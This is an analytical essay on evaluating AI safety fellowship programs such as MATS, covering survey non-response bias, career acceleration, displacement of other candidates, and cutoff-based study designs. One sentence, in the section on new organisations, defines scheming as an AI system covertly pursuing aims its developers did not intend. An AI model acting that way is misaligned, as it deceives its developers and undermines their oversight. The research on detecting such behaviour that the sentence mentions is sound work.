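Neither extreme is believable. For the true rate to be below 50%, no more than about a quarter of the non-respondents could have been working on alignment, making them about a third as likely to do so as the respondents. That is a large difference between two groups that passed the same admissions process, but it is possible.

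### Why a low response rate does not prove a large bias

According to a report by the US National Academies, low response rates do not reliably produce large biases, so the fact that most people did not answer a survey is not enough reason to ignore it. The report cites a 2008 compilation by Groves and Peytcheva of 59 specialised studies, which found very little correlation between a survey's non-response rate and the bias in its results.

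Under this formula, a survey with a lower response rate can have a smaller bias. If 20% of alumni don't answer and their placement rate is 50 points lower than respondents', the survey overstates the placement rate by 10 points. If 60% don't answer but their rate is only 10 points lower, it overstates the rate by 6 points. A low response rate makes a large error possible, but whether there is one depends on why people didn't answer.

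Low response rates can also make results look worse than they are. Researchers who survey organisations find that people in higher positions are less likely to respond. An alumnus who runs a new research organisation may have less time for a questionnaire than one who is still looking for work. Klinger (2026), in *Predicting Whether MAIA Worked*, describes the same uncertainty about a tool that many users receive through government agencies. Perhaps only the most successful users answer the surveys, but the bias could equally run the other way.

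Some of MATS's less satisfied alumni answered the survey in 2024. One called the experience slightly negative overall and said it had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. The respondents therefore weren't all enthusiasts, but we can't tell from their replies how many unhappy alumni didn't respond.

### Checking the survey against MATS's later count

Checking where alumni work without relying on their survey replies would show whether the 2024 survey overstated the placement rate. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS replied that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey's job data were incomplete but the information was "usually publicly available".

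In a later call for applications, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It did not explain how it got this figure, but in the same sentence it mentioned more than 200 alumni at organisations such as Anthropic, RAND and METR. Only 72 people answered the 2024 alumni survey and 123 the 2025 one, at most 195 people in total. MATS must therefore have had another source for at least some of these alumni, most likely the public profiles it had said it was checking.

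If the 80% does cover everyone, non-response probably had little effect on the 78%. An 80% rate among the 156 alumni of the first four programs would mean that about 82% of non-respondents were working in the field, slightly more than among respondents.

However, the two figures cover slightly different things. The later one includes alumni of more recent programs, counts security work, and allows more time for people to find jobs. Suppose that 300 people had graduated before 2025 and 240 of them worked in the field. In the extreme case where all 144 from the more recent programs were among the 240, 96 of the other 156, or 62%, would work in the field, and the survey would have been 16 points too high. The worst case in the table, 42 points, is much harder to reconcile with the later count.

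Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also didn't depend on alumni replying, because it used their profiles to compile data on nine fellowships. About a third of the people in the dataset came from MATS. Clay found that 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety. He extracted the data partly with AI tools and judged by eye who counted, so this is only a rough check. But it gives no sign that placement rates fall sharply once alumni who don't answer surveys are included.

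### Alumni who went to work on AI capabilities

The 2024 survey may have been less accurate about how many alumni work on AI capabilities, an outcome MATS would prefer to avoid. Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was doing so. MATS later disclosed in a correction that two more alumni from the same programs had reported capabilities work, but they first answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. Adding them would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considered that figure misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also answered late.

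MATS has since said that its long-run career data show about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. The survey's ratio was 35 to 1. Chance could account for the difference, because if the true ratio was 8 to 1, a random sample of 36 people would include at most one capabilities worker about 8% of the time. Some alumni may also have changed jobs after the survey, and the career data may cover more cohorts. But people who had moved into capabilities work had an obvious reason not to answer, since MATS exists to reduce the risks from AI. The late replies are at least consistent with such people being less likely to respond.

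This kind of bias might not affect the placement rate much. If 8% of non-respondents worked on capabilities, compared with 1.4% of respondents, the survey would understate the share of alumni in capabilities work by three to four percentage points. That error is small in absolute terms, but the true share would be more than three times the reported one.

### Publications and credit to the program

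The later count of jobs doesn't show whether the survey's other results were accurate. MATS reported that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the fellowship, most commonly a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field. People who had published may have been more likely to respond than people whose projects failed, even if both groups now work in AI safety. Depending on how many of the 84 people who did not answer had published, the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 85%. MATS could narrow this range without contacting anyone, because papers and forum posts are public.

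How much credit alumni give the program is harder to check. Suppose that 80% of both respondents and non-respondents work in the field, but 90% of respondents think the fellowship helped them and only 50% of non-respondents do. At MATS's response rate, nonresponse would not bias the placement rate, but it would inflate the share of alumni crediting the program by about 22 percentage points. This pattern is plausible, since people who think a fellowship made no difference have little reason to describe its effects.

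MATS found that 78% of respondents might not have produced their publication without the fellowship. Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so the 78% must refer to a smaller group, presumably the 49 or so with a publication. That would be about 38 people, a quarter of the 156 alumni. Most of the other alumni did not answer, and some of them would no doubt have said the same.

Respondents can also skip questions, which creates the same problem on a smaller scale. About 39 respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave further details, 64% had accepted an offer. That is 25 people if all 39 gave details, but about 13 if only 20 did, and the outcomes of the other 19 would then be unknown.

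### Two other MATS surveys

MATS runs an extension that lets some fellows continue their research for several months after the main program. Fifty people applied for the extension that ran from April to July 2024, and 36 took part. About five months later, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of the 36 participants. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job or other paid position.

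Most of these fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. It treated the three unemployed alumni as a partial failure of its own career support. Evidently people whose plans had gone badly were willing to say so, at least when MATS interviewed them as well as sending a questionnaire.

Half the group still didn't take part, though, and the summary gives its employment results as percentages of "scholars" when they are percentages of the 18 who did. The 16 people who answered MATS's earlier survey of the same group, at the end of the extension, were mainly at the London office, so people there may have been easier to reach. About 45% of the group worked in that office, but as many worked remotely. Remote fellows had less contact with staff and perhaps fewer connections in the field, so they might have found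 it harder to get a job.

The next table shows what the missing people could do to these results and to two from the 2024 alumni survey.

| Measure | Respondents | Reported share | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 alumni survey: job or internship in alignment | 72 of about 156 | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| 2024 alumni survey: published alignment research | 72 of about 156 | 68% | 31% | 85% |
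| 2024 extension: full-time AI safety work | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31% | 81% |
| 2024 extension: unemployed | 18 of 36 | 17% | 8% | 58% |

MATS's 2025 alumni survey had more respondents, 123, but probably a lower response rate. In its call for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows to date. If it sent the survey to roughly that many people, about 28% answered, and the possible range for any result is 72 points wide. The survey's overlapping employment columns don't narrow that range.

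The 2024 extension cohort appears in both the extension follow-up and the 2025 survey. In the table that MATS published from the 2025 survey, only four respondents had that extension as their latest cohort, and all four worked at AI safety organisations and had published. Of the 18 people from the extension whom MATS had reached the year before, three were unemployed. Some may have found work in between, and anyone who later joined another cohort would appear elsewhere in the table. But four people out of 36, all successful, is about what we would expect if successful alumni were more inclined to answer.

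The "upper bound" in MATS's May 2026 analysis of these results is based on a judgement about who tends to reply. A strict upper bound on the placement rate would assume that everyone who did not answer was working in the field. The analysis also wrongly treats missing answers as "no". For example, a respondent who skipped the question about funding counts as having received none. This lowers some of the reported rates, so they may not be upper bounds.

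### Estimating the results of people who did not answer

An evaluator who wants to report a range narrower than 54 points has to make some assumption about the people who didn't respond. ML4Good said it had done so in its 2026 impact assessment, in a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programs. It didn't describe its method there, and the choice of method can change the result considerably.

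Suppose a program has 100 alumni. Forty answer its first email, and 32 of them work in AI safety. Another 20 answer only after several reminders, and 12 of them work in the field. The placement rate among respondents is 44 of 60, or 73%. If the 40 who never answered resemble the respondents as a whole, the true rate is also 73%. If they resemble the late respondents, the true rate is 68%. If placement keeps falling as people become harder to reach, so that only 40% of the silent group work in the field, the true rate is 60%.

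The middle assumption is often a sensible starting point, since people who needed several reminders almost didn't answer. But it can be badly wrong if the late respondents were just busy and those who never answered had left the field.

Klinger proposes predicting outcomes from data the organisation already has for everyone, in that case users' conversations with the tool. A fellowship could do the same with application scores and mentors' ratings. But people with identical scores can have very different careers. If the people who did well are also the ones who answer, a prediction based on their replies will be too optimistic about the rest. MATS's application data predict mentors' ratings only moderately well, so using them this way would probably not remove much of the bias.

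### Getting the missing information

The most direct remedy is to get more people to respond. Before participants arrive at a bootcamp, ML4Good asks them to commit to completing its later surveys, which costs it almost nothing. Paying respondents can also help. Coefficient Giving's 2020 survey paid $200 per person and had a response rate of about 90%, though the people invited were well connected and might have responded for less.

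A program can pay only a random sample of its non-respondents. MATS could have picked 30 of its 84 non-respondents at random and offered each of them $200. The offers would have totaled $6,000, or 40% of the $15,000 stipend it offered each summer 2026 fellow. If all 30 had answered and 18 of them worked on alignment, the estimate for all 156 alumni would have been 68%, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If only 20 of the 30 had answered, a third of the original uncertainty would have remained. The sample should be random because the people who are easiest to find are probably not typical. A program should also avoid regularly paying only late respondents, because alumni will learn to wait for the payment before answering.

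Public profiles are better suited than surveys to measuring employment. Arb Research also traced the careers of AI Safety Camp's participants because only about 10% of them answered its survey. Its preferred estimate from the career records was 8%, compared with 17% from the survey. The two methods differed in more ways than who was missing, but the gap is large enough to justify the extra work of tracing careers. BlueDot Impact also combined a survey with online searches for its 2022 course.

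Searching for alumni online reduces the reliance on survey replies, but some people can't be found. BlueDot looked for signs of work motivated by AI safety, so it would probably have missed someone who ignored the survey and had a sparse profile or a confidential government job. An outdated profile causes the opposite error if its owner has left the field. A program can make the uncertainty from untraced alumni clear by reporting them separately. If it finds 70 of 100 alumni working in AI safety and 15 working elsewhere, and can't trace the other 15, the true rate is between 70% and 85% if the profiles are accurate.

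Profiles can't show whether people think a program helped them or whether they learned anything that doesn't appear on a CV. Answering those questions still requires a survey, and the money for following up with non-respondents is better spent on that than on asking people where they work.

To publish the range of possible results, a program need only state how many people were eligible and how many answered, yet Thomas-Walters found a response rate for just two of the 17 programs. When the response rate is low, the range will usually be too wide to guide a funder. But readers can still use it to judge a headline figure, by asking how badly the alumni who didn't answer would have to be doing for the program to look unimpressive.

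## Does it matter if most alumni would have entered anyway?

Talent programs can do a lot for people who would have entered the field without them. Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, has said that its main goal is to move talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not exist purely to find jobs for people who would otherwise have missed out. MATS therefore picks the strongest applicants. If speed is the right goal, a high share of alumni who would have entered anyway may just mean that MATS is choosing well.

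### Entering the field sooner

Kidd argues that a fellowship could save a capable person a year or more by supplying a mentor at once. Researchers develop slowly, many people drop out along the way, and much of what they need to learn comes from working with experienced researchers, who have little time to spare. Kidd also argues that fellows with a better option would have taken it, because MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a job at an established safety organisation.

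Fellows' own accounts are consistent with this. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they would otherwise have been doing, they mostly mentioned working at a technology company, studying alone or doing research alone. Of the 17 who also compared the value of that time with the fellowship, nine said they would have spent it somewhat less usefully and eight said much less usefully.

How acceleration compares with bringing in new people depends on how long extra safety work stays useful. Let B be the number of alumni who would have entered anyway, and a the average number of years by which the program speeds them up. Let E be the number who enter only because of the program, and H the number of years after it during which extra work matters. Then:

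Person-years gained = (B × a) + (E × H)

The formula assumes that a is no longer than H, that everyone who enters stays until the end of the period, that all years of work are equally valuable, and that no alumnus takes a job someone else would have filled. In the earlier example of 100 alumni, 65 would have entered anyway and 15 entered because of the program. Suppose the program also led each of the 65 to enter a year earlier.

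| Years for which extra work matters | Person-years from acceleration | Person-years from new entrants | Share from acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 15 | 81% |
| 2 | 65 | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 65 | 75 | 46% |
| 10 | 65 | 150 | 30% |
| 20 | 65 | 300 | 18% |

Many people in the field expect the period to be short because they think AI systems may soon be able to do most jobs, after which human safety research could come too late or add little. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033. With seven years left, acceleration would supply 65 of the 170 person-years, or 38%.

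Short timelines raise acceleration's share of the program's benefit only because new entrants have less time to contribute. Acceleration still adds the same 65 person-years, and the total benefit falls. Short timelines could still make acceleration more valuable if a year of work now is worth more than a year later, for example because early research guides what others do. And if only the next two years matter, someone who would otherwise have entered in three years is effectively a new entrant.

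The result is at least as sensitive to how much time the program saves. If it saves each person a year, acceleration and new entrants contribute equally when H is about 4.3 years. If it saves three months, they do so when H is just over one year.

The available evidence on time saved is mainly about publications. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 14% of respondents said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. Counting six months for everyone in the first group and a year for everyone in the second gives an average of about two months per respondent. If the program in the example saved only two months for each of the 65 people it accelerated, the work of its 15 new entrants would exceed that total saving within nine months.

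How much sooner someone published is a poor guide to how much sooner their career began, though. Someone might publish a few months sooner but start their first safety job a year sooner, or the reverse. Many respondents also thought their publication might never have existed without MATS, and the answers could overlap. One alumnus who had organised two conferences reported that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months.

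People also seem to be entering the field faster. Kairos (2026), which supports university groups and runs research programs and workshops, once estimated that its most promising participants took one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency and are leaving degrees or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. People that determined would probably have moved quickly without Kairos. If someone would have needed only nine months alone, a program can save them at most nine months.

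For less selective programs, acceleration could matter even if each person gains little. BlueDot says its 2022 course sped up 85 people. If each gained six months, the total would equal about two years of work from each of the course's 20 new entrants.

### A few exceptional participants

Someone who selects participants for ML4Good's bootcamps has said that a cohort of about 15 exists mainly for its best three members, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The organisers admit the others partly because they can't tell exactly who the best three will be, and partly because a larger group costs less per person. Kairos likewise assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent", meaning that a small share of people do most of the good. In SPAR, its largest research program, it concentrates on roughly the top tenth of participants. If this view is right, a program's average effect could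 be small even though it greatly benefits one or two people with very high impact.

The evaluator who audited 17 programs drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. The most impressive applicants are the most likely to enter the field on their own, so a program may make more difference to people near the admission cutoff.

Which of them is right depends on how exceptional the top people are. Let V be the value of a person's work if they enter the field, and q the chance that they would enter without the program. If the program makes entry certain, the expected gain from admitting that person is:

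V × (1 − q)

Suppose that each of the 12 ordinary participants has a V of 1 and a 40% chance of entering anyway, so the program gains 0.6 from each of them. Each of the top three has a V of 20 and a 90% chance of entering anyway, so the program gains 2 from each. The top three then account for 83% of the value of the cohort's work but only 45% of the program's effect. Judging the program by their careers would overstate its effect, but it still gains more than three times as much from each of them as from an ordinary participant. It would gain more from an ordinary participant only if the work of each top participant were worth less than six times as much as an ordinary participant's.

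Programs can also help people who were certain to enter. In the same example, making one of the top three 10% more productive would be worth 2 units, as much as raising that person's chance of entry from 90% to 100%. In the MATS survey, however, only 8% of respondents said the fellowship had made the quality of their publication "much higher".

MATS's publication records show that results are uneven, but not how uneven. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) covers 26 alumni whose latest cohort it labels 5.0. They averaged about 42 citations each, but 12 had no recorded publication, so the other 14 must have averaged about 77. A few of those 14 might have most of the citations, or all of them might have similar numbers.

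Some people who later did well received little encouragement early on. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, describes several cases in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. At a workshop in 2015, an organiser told him he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI later turned him down twice without an interview. An AI lab declined to renew Beth Barnes's contract and offered her a very junior operations job instead. She later led a project evaluating advanced AI systems at the Alignment Research Center, where Chan also worked.

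These careers don't necessarily show that exceptional people succeed whatever happens. Barnes also says that MLAB, a Redwood Research bootcamp, helped to change her view of her own ability. She had probably missed the usual admission standard on its coding test, but found when working alongside others that she wasn't especially slow. Chan also knew a few people who had given up on AI safety after rejections from MATS and another program. Some of them might have become outstanding researchers with more help, but looking only at successful careers leaves them out.

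Programs may also struggle to recognise their top three. Chan collected one senior researcher's early and later judgements of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ML4Good selector reports more success and cannot recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of a cohort finishing among the best tenth. In a cohort of 15, though, the lowest tenth is only one or two people.

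To settle the dispute, an evaluator would need to follow top-rated applicants who did not take part, for example because of visa problems or family commitments. If they did outstanding work about as often as top-rated participants, the program would be adding little where its defenders say it adds most. Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff can't answer this, because exceptional candidates are rarely near it. The study would also take a long time, since a bootcamp with three top-rated participants per cohort would need ten cohorts to reach 30.

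### Saving employers the search

A program could help employers decide whom to hire even if all its alumni would have entered the field anyway. One safety organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Spending five minutes on each would take about 56 hours, before any tests or interviews. Employers also worry about choosing badly, because they have few senior people to supervise a weak hire. The people MATS interviewed about hiring saw fellowships as an important source of candidates, because experienced researchers can observe a fellow for months.

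If screening were the main benefit, a cheaper program might provide it. Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. At MATS's current rate, a four-week stipend would be about $6,000, a third of the twelve-week stipend. Others wanted longer trials, because three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

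Fellowships also take some of the senior researchers' time that screening is meant to save. If mentors spend two hours a week on each of 120 fellows for twelve weeks, that is 2,880 hours. If 90 of the fellows then get jobs, the program would have to save employers 32 hours per hire to make up for it. That is possible, given how long some hiring processes are, and mentors also get help with their research.

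Some of the advantage fellows gain comes from putting other people at a disadvantage. When employers treat a fellowship as proof of ability, equally able applicants whom the program rejected look worse. The field gains when people are better matched to jobs, but a fellow who gets a job merely because of the credential has taken it from someone else.

Programs could pass on what they learn about people they don't admit. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggests telling rejected applicants who met the standard that they did, and inviting them to skip the first stage of applying to similar programs. Kairos is testing a database in which programs and employers can share information about applicants and participants who consent. Either would let more people benefit from screening and would cost far less than another fellowship place.

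### Collaborators and new organisations

Fellows who would have entered anyway may still meet people they would not have met elsewhere. In the MATS survey, 63% of respondents met a research collaborator through the fellowship and 54% met a mentor or adviser, while 15% made no connection of the kinds MATS asked about. Many might have met other collaborators by moving to Berkeley or London on their own, so these figures do not measure how much the fellowship improved their connections.

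New organisations are a more tangible result. MATS says that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organisation. The best-known is Apollo Research, founded by Marius Hobbhahn. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo tests advanced models before release for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

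Hobbhahn was already heading into AI safety, so the fellowship would get no credit for him in a count of new entrants. Yet in MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the founders of an organisation need to know and trust one another. Working near potential colleagues for months could plausibly build that trust, whereas a grant for solitary research would not.

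The grant Hobbhahn already held may also deserve some credit. A funder's page, also titled *Marius Hobbhahn*, records a $30,103 stipend awarded in July 2022 for nine months of independent research alongside his doctorate. It lists Apollo among the outcomes and notes that he had already published good safety research.

If Apollo needed both the stipend and MATS, adding their separate effects would count it twice, as with the overlapping claims of MATS and AI Safety Camp. If either would have been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing, so their separate effects would add up to zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, takes the average of each contributor's added effect across every order in which they could have joined. In both cases, it gives the stipend and MATS half the credit each. That avoids double counting, but a funder deciding whether to keep paying for MATS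 still needs to know what would happen without it.

If Apollo had not been founded, its founders would probably have done other safety work, and AI companies might have hired different evaluators or expanded their own testing. The gain from Apollo is the difference between its work and those alternatives, which could still be large. Jesse Hoogland, who attended MATS in the same cohort and founded the research organisation Timaeus, thinks something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

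Some people doubt that good founders need a program. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd replies that although many founders succeed alone, the start-up incubator Y Combinator has produced great companies. But Y Combinator also selects its founders carefully, so, as with MATS, it is unclear whether they would have succeeded anyway. Kidd's own experience is more persuasive. He says that without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow.

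A critic of Kidd's article argued that encouraging young people to start organisations would mostly produce companies that sell training environments to large AI developers, and that these companies probably make things worse. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. He acknowledges that, as a founder, he has a stake in the argument. Proving that an organisation exists because of a program would not show how much good the organisation does.

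### Would someone equally good have taken the job?

Displacement could reduce most of these benefits. It lowers the value of helping people enter the field sooner, as well as the value of adding new entrants, because an alumnus who starts a year early may take a job that someone else would have held for that year.

The gain from an alumnus taking a post is the value of their work minus the value of the work that would otherwise have been done in that post. If the alumnus produces 10 units a year and the runner-up would have produced 9, the field gains 1. If the post would have stayed empty, it gains 10. This assumes that the runner-up does no other safety work. If they find another job in the field, the gain is larger. In the example of 100 alumni, suppose that four-fifths of the posts would otherwise have gone to equally good people, who left the field when they missed out. The 15 new entrants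 would then be worth only three, and the 65 person-years from acceleration only 13.

Heavy-tailed returns make displacement less of a problem for the best alumni. If one researcher is worth 20 ordinary ones, the runner-up is unlikely to be as good. Displacement matters more for typical alumni, who compete with many people of similar ability.

There may now be many such people. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from AI safety research programs in 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated the whole workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, of whom 600 did technical work. Kidd has written that the number of deployed researchers grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 80%. Growth of 25% would add about 150 technical posts in a year, not counting vacancies left by people who leave.

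These numbers are hard to reconcile with the placement rates programs advertise. If 80% of 2,000 fellows went into AI safety jobs, they would fill 1,600 posts, more than the entire field had in 2025 on that estimate. The field has grown since then, and the estimate may have been too low. Some fellows attend more than one program, return to a degree or already work in AI safety. Żurek doubts that the 80% reported by MATS applies to all fellowships, especially short or remote ones. The programs probably could not all place fellows at MATS's rate without displacing many other candidates.

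Employers sometimes leave posts empty for months, and some say they would rather do so than hire the wrong person. If an employer rejects everyone below a fixed standard, a program that brings one more person up to that standard fills a post that would have stayed vacant, whereas if the employer takes the best applicant available, the program mostly changes who gets the job. 80,000 Hours has come closest to addressing this question. It reports that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering, but this doesn't show that the employer's next choice would have been worse.

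Recent assessments mostly agree that experienced people are scarcer than junior researchers. Żurek finds too few senior researchers who can mentor others and too few research managers, who need not be great researchers themselves. She also reports that senior operations staff are hard to hire, and cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest gap was generalists, people who can run organisations and projects, and has since started a program for them. MATS has added a track for founders and people who want to help the field grow.

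The evidence is weaker for founders. Żurek suspects there are too few but found no solid data, and says the real shortage could be of support for existing founders. She acknowledges that she had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on what MATS and a few grantmakers had published. MATS's own interviews gathered impressions from 23 people and did not count vacancies.

Demand for junior researchers may fall further. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, because AI would do more of it. These organisations found that senior engineers got better results from AI tools because they could spot badly designed code that junior colleagues tended to accept. When interviewed, though, the organisations still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, which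 is roughly what MATS trains people to do.

Fellowships might ease the shortage of mentors as well as add junior researchers. Kidd says that several MATS mentors, including Neel Nanda, credit the program with helping them learn to lead research. Alumni may also become mentors after a few years, but the case for accelerating careers is strongest when little time remains. If AI makes human safety research obsolete within two years, few of the 2026 fellows will have become senior enough to supervise anyone. Many of them could if the field has 20 years, but bringing their careers forward by a few months would then matter much less.

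Employers could help measure displacement directly by recording, each time they hire an alumnus, who their second choice was and whether they would have hired that person or left the post empty. A few dozen such records would show how often a program had filled a post that would otherwise have stayed empty and how often it had only changed who got the job.

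## How could selection be told apart from program effect?

The most direct way to estimate a program's effect is to compare the people it admits with similar people it turns away. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for such comparisons in her 2026 audit, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. She covered 17 programs, including MATS, LASR Labs, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, Talos and ERA. She used AI to find and extract their published results, then checked every figure against the live web page.

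| What programs publish | Number of the 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind their results | 2 |
| Caveats alongside their headline figure | 2 |

By her count, at least $70 million has gone into such programs. She found that some of the highest placement rates appeared only in recruitment posts or appeals to donors, and that several organisations gave different figures in different places. She saw nothing malicious in this, since figures can easily come to conflict as an organisation updates its evidence. Her audit covers only what programs publish, so it may miss better evidence that some of them hold privately.

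Ryan Kidd of MATS says that Coefficient Giving, the programs' largest funder, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the results publicly. Kidd thinks these investigations may be better than an outside evaluation would be, because judging the value of safety research takes expertise that few evaluators have. Other readers of the audit replied that evaluation is a separate skill, and that publishing the work would let people check and improve it. Expertise in safety research also isn't needed to find out whether a rejected applicant now works at a safety organisation.

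The audit has had some effect. It prompted ML4Good, which was not one of the 17, to publish the impact assessment described earlier. MATS said it was working on its own new analysis. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how the programs it funds track their results.

### Applicants on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, as economists have done for exam schools and research grants. Her main outcome would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Programs already have application scores, and an evaluator could find most of the outcomes in public profiles and papers. A program could therefore study its past rounds without changing how it runs. It would need the applicants' consent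 or a documented legal basis for using their data.

Public records are especially useful because rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey. The closest example Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism is a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared people who had attended the movement's conferences with people who had not. Only about 5% of the comparison group responded.

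The method assumes that people just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike. Lawrence Chan's data on 60 junior researchers give this some support. When a senior researcher rated the same people again later, the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. Some of them had no doubt improved or done worse than expected in the meantime, but with shifts of that size, the difference between a 7.1 and a 6.9 means little.

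MATS, the program with the most detailed admissions data, has no clean cutoff because mentors make the final choice. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 applicants at the mentor stage into tenths by composite score. Mentors ranked 19.0% of the lowest tenth, 1.6% of the fourth, 28.3% of the fifth and 37.9% of the highest. These figures show no floor, although the accompanying text describes a strong one below which almost nobody gets ranked.

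The earlier gate, which decides who reaches the mentors, has no sharp score cutoff either. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows that 16% of the lowest-scoring fifth of empirical-track applicants reached the mentor stage, as did 58% of the second-highest fifth. Most applicants who pass the gate are still not admitted. If passing it raised an applicant's chance of admission from 5% to 15%, and the fellowship raised a participant's chance of working in the field by 30 percentage points, that chance would differ by only 3 points between applicants on either side of the gate. Dividing this difference by the 10-point increase in admission would recover the 30-point effect, but would also multiply the margin of error by ten.

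For a better comparison, an evaluator could use the mentors' own lists and compare the last few people each stream made offers to with the first few on its waiting list. In the summer 2026 round, 63 people were waitlisted, all of whom at least one stream had wanted enough to rank. The evaluator would have to track any waitlisted people who later received offers.

Any such study estimates the effect on marginal applicants. Thomas-Walters considers this the most useful estimate for a funder deciding whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but not necessarily for deciding whether the program should exist. The estimate could miss most of the benefit if, as the ML4Good selector believes, a cohort's value comes mainly from its best three members.

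A study of past rounds could also be manipulated. One reader of the audit pointed out that MATS could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was flattering. Publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone looks at the data would make manipulation harder, as would having someone classify each person's career without knowing who had been admitted. Because people list fellowships on their profiles, someone else would first have to remove those mentions.

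### How many people would the study need?

Let p₁ be the share of narrowly admitted people who enter the field, and p₀ the share of near misses who do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

If half of the near misses enter the field and the program raises that share to 65%, n is 167. A single fellowship cohort might have 30 people close enough to the cutoff on each side. The table shows the smallest effect that studies of different sizes would probably detect, again assuming that half of the near misses enter the field.

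| People on each side of the cutoff | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 30 (one cohort) | 32 points |
| 60 (two cohorts) | 24 points |
| 150 (five cohorts) | 16 points |
| 300 (ten cohorts) | 11 points |

LASR Labs has 12 to 16 people in a cohort, so it could learn almost nothing from one round. These figures are optimistic because they depend on the assumption that everyone near the cutoff is equally promising. A full regression discontinuity analysis also estimates how outcomes rise with the score on each side of the cutoff, which usually takes more than twice as many people.

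A small study could do harm if people misread it. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so an estimated gain of 10 points would be consistent with anything from a loss of 15 to a gain of 35. A careless reader might conclude that the program doesn't work, when the study was too small to show whether it did.

Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data from several programs, although the average result might not hold for any one of them. MATS has run enough rounds to reach 150 people on each side by itself. But summer 2026 was the first round with a central review, so an evaluator would have to reconstruct each stream's choices for most earlier rounds. Applicants to the summer 2026 round won't reach the 18-month mark until late 2027.

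### Near misses who get help later

Many rejected applicants try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 returning applicants, 26% of the summer 2026 pool. Others who narrowly missed a place join a different fellowship. Programs encourage both. In a collection of rejection letters from more than 20 organisations in and around the field, almost all invite people to reapply, and nearly half recommend BlueDot. Horizon, which prepares people for careers in American policy, offers its top rejected applicants an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to lists of promising candidates.

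This is good for the applicants but makes the program's effect harder to see. If a share r of the near misses later take part in the same program or an equally good one, and benefit as much, then:

Measured difference = (1 − r) × program effect

If r, the share of rejected people who go on to take part, is 40%, a true effect of 15 points would show up as 9, and a study would need about 460 people in each group instead of 167. The 26% is the share of applicants who had previously been rejected or had otherwise not taken up a place, so it is not an estimate of r. For near misses r could be high, since returning applicants are more than twice as likely as newcomers to be ranked by a mentor.

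Dropping these people from the comparison would make the program look better than it is, because they are probably among the most persistent of the near misses, and the remaining group would have a lower baseline than the people admitted. The evaluator should keep them in and report how many later took part. The smaller figure of 9 points is also useful because it measures what one more place in this program adds when other programs exist. The 15 points come closer to the effect of getting a fellowship at all. Rejection can also discourage people, as it did the Dutch grant applicants, and that would widen the gap between admitted and rejected applicants rather than narrow it.

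MATS's application form asks only whether someone has applied before, not when or how far they got. MATS's May 2026 analysis recommends recording both, which would let an evaluator track narrowly rejected applicants from one round to the next.

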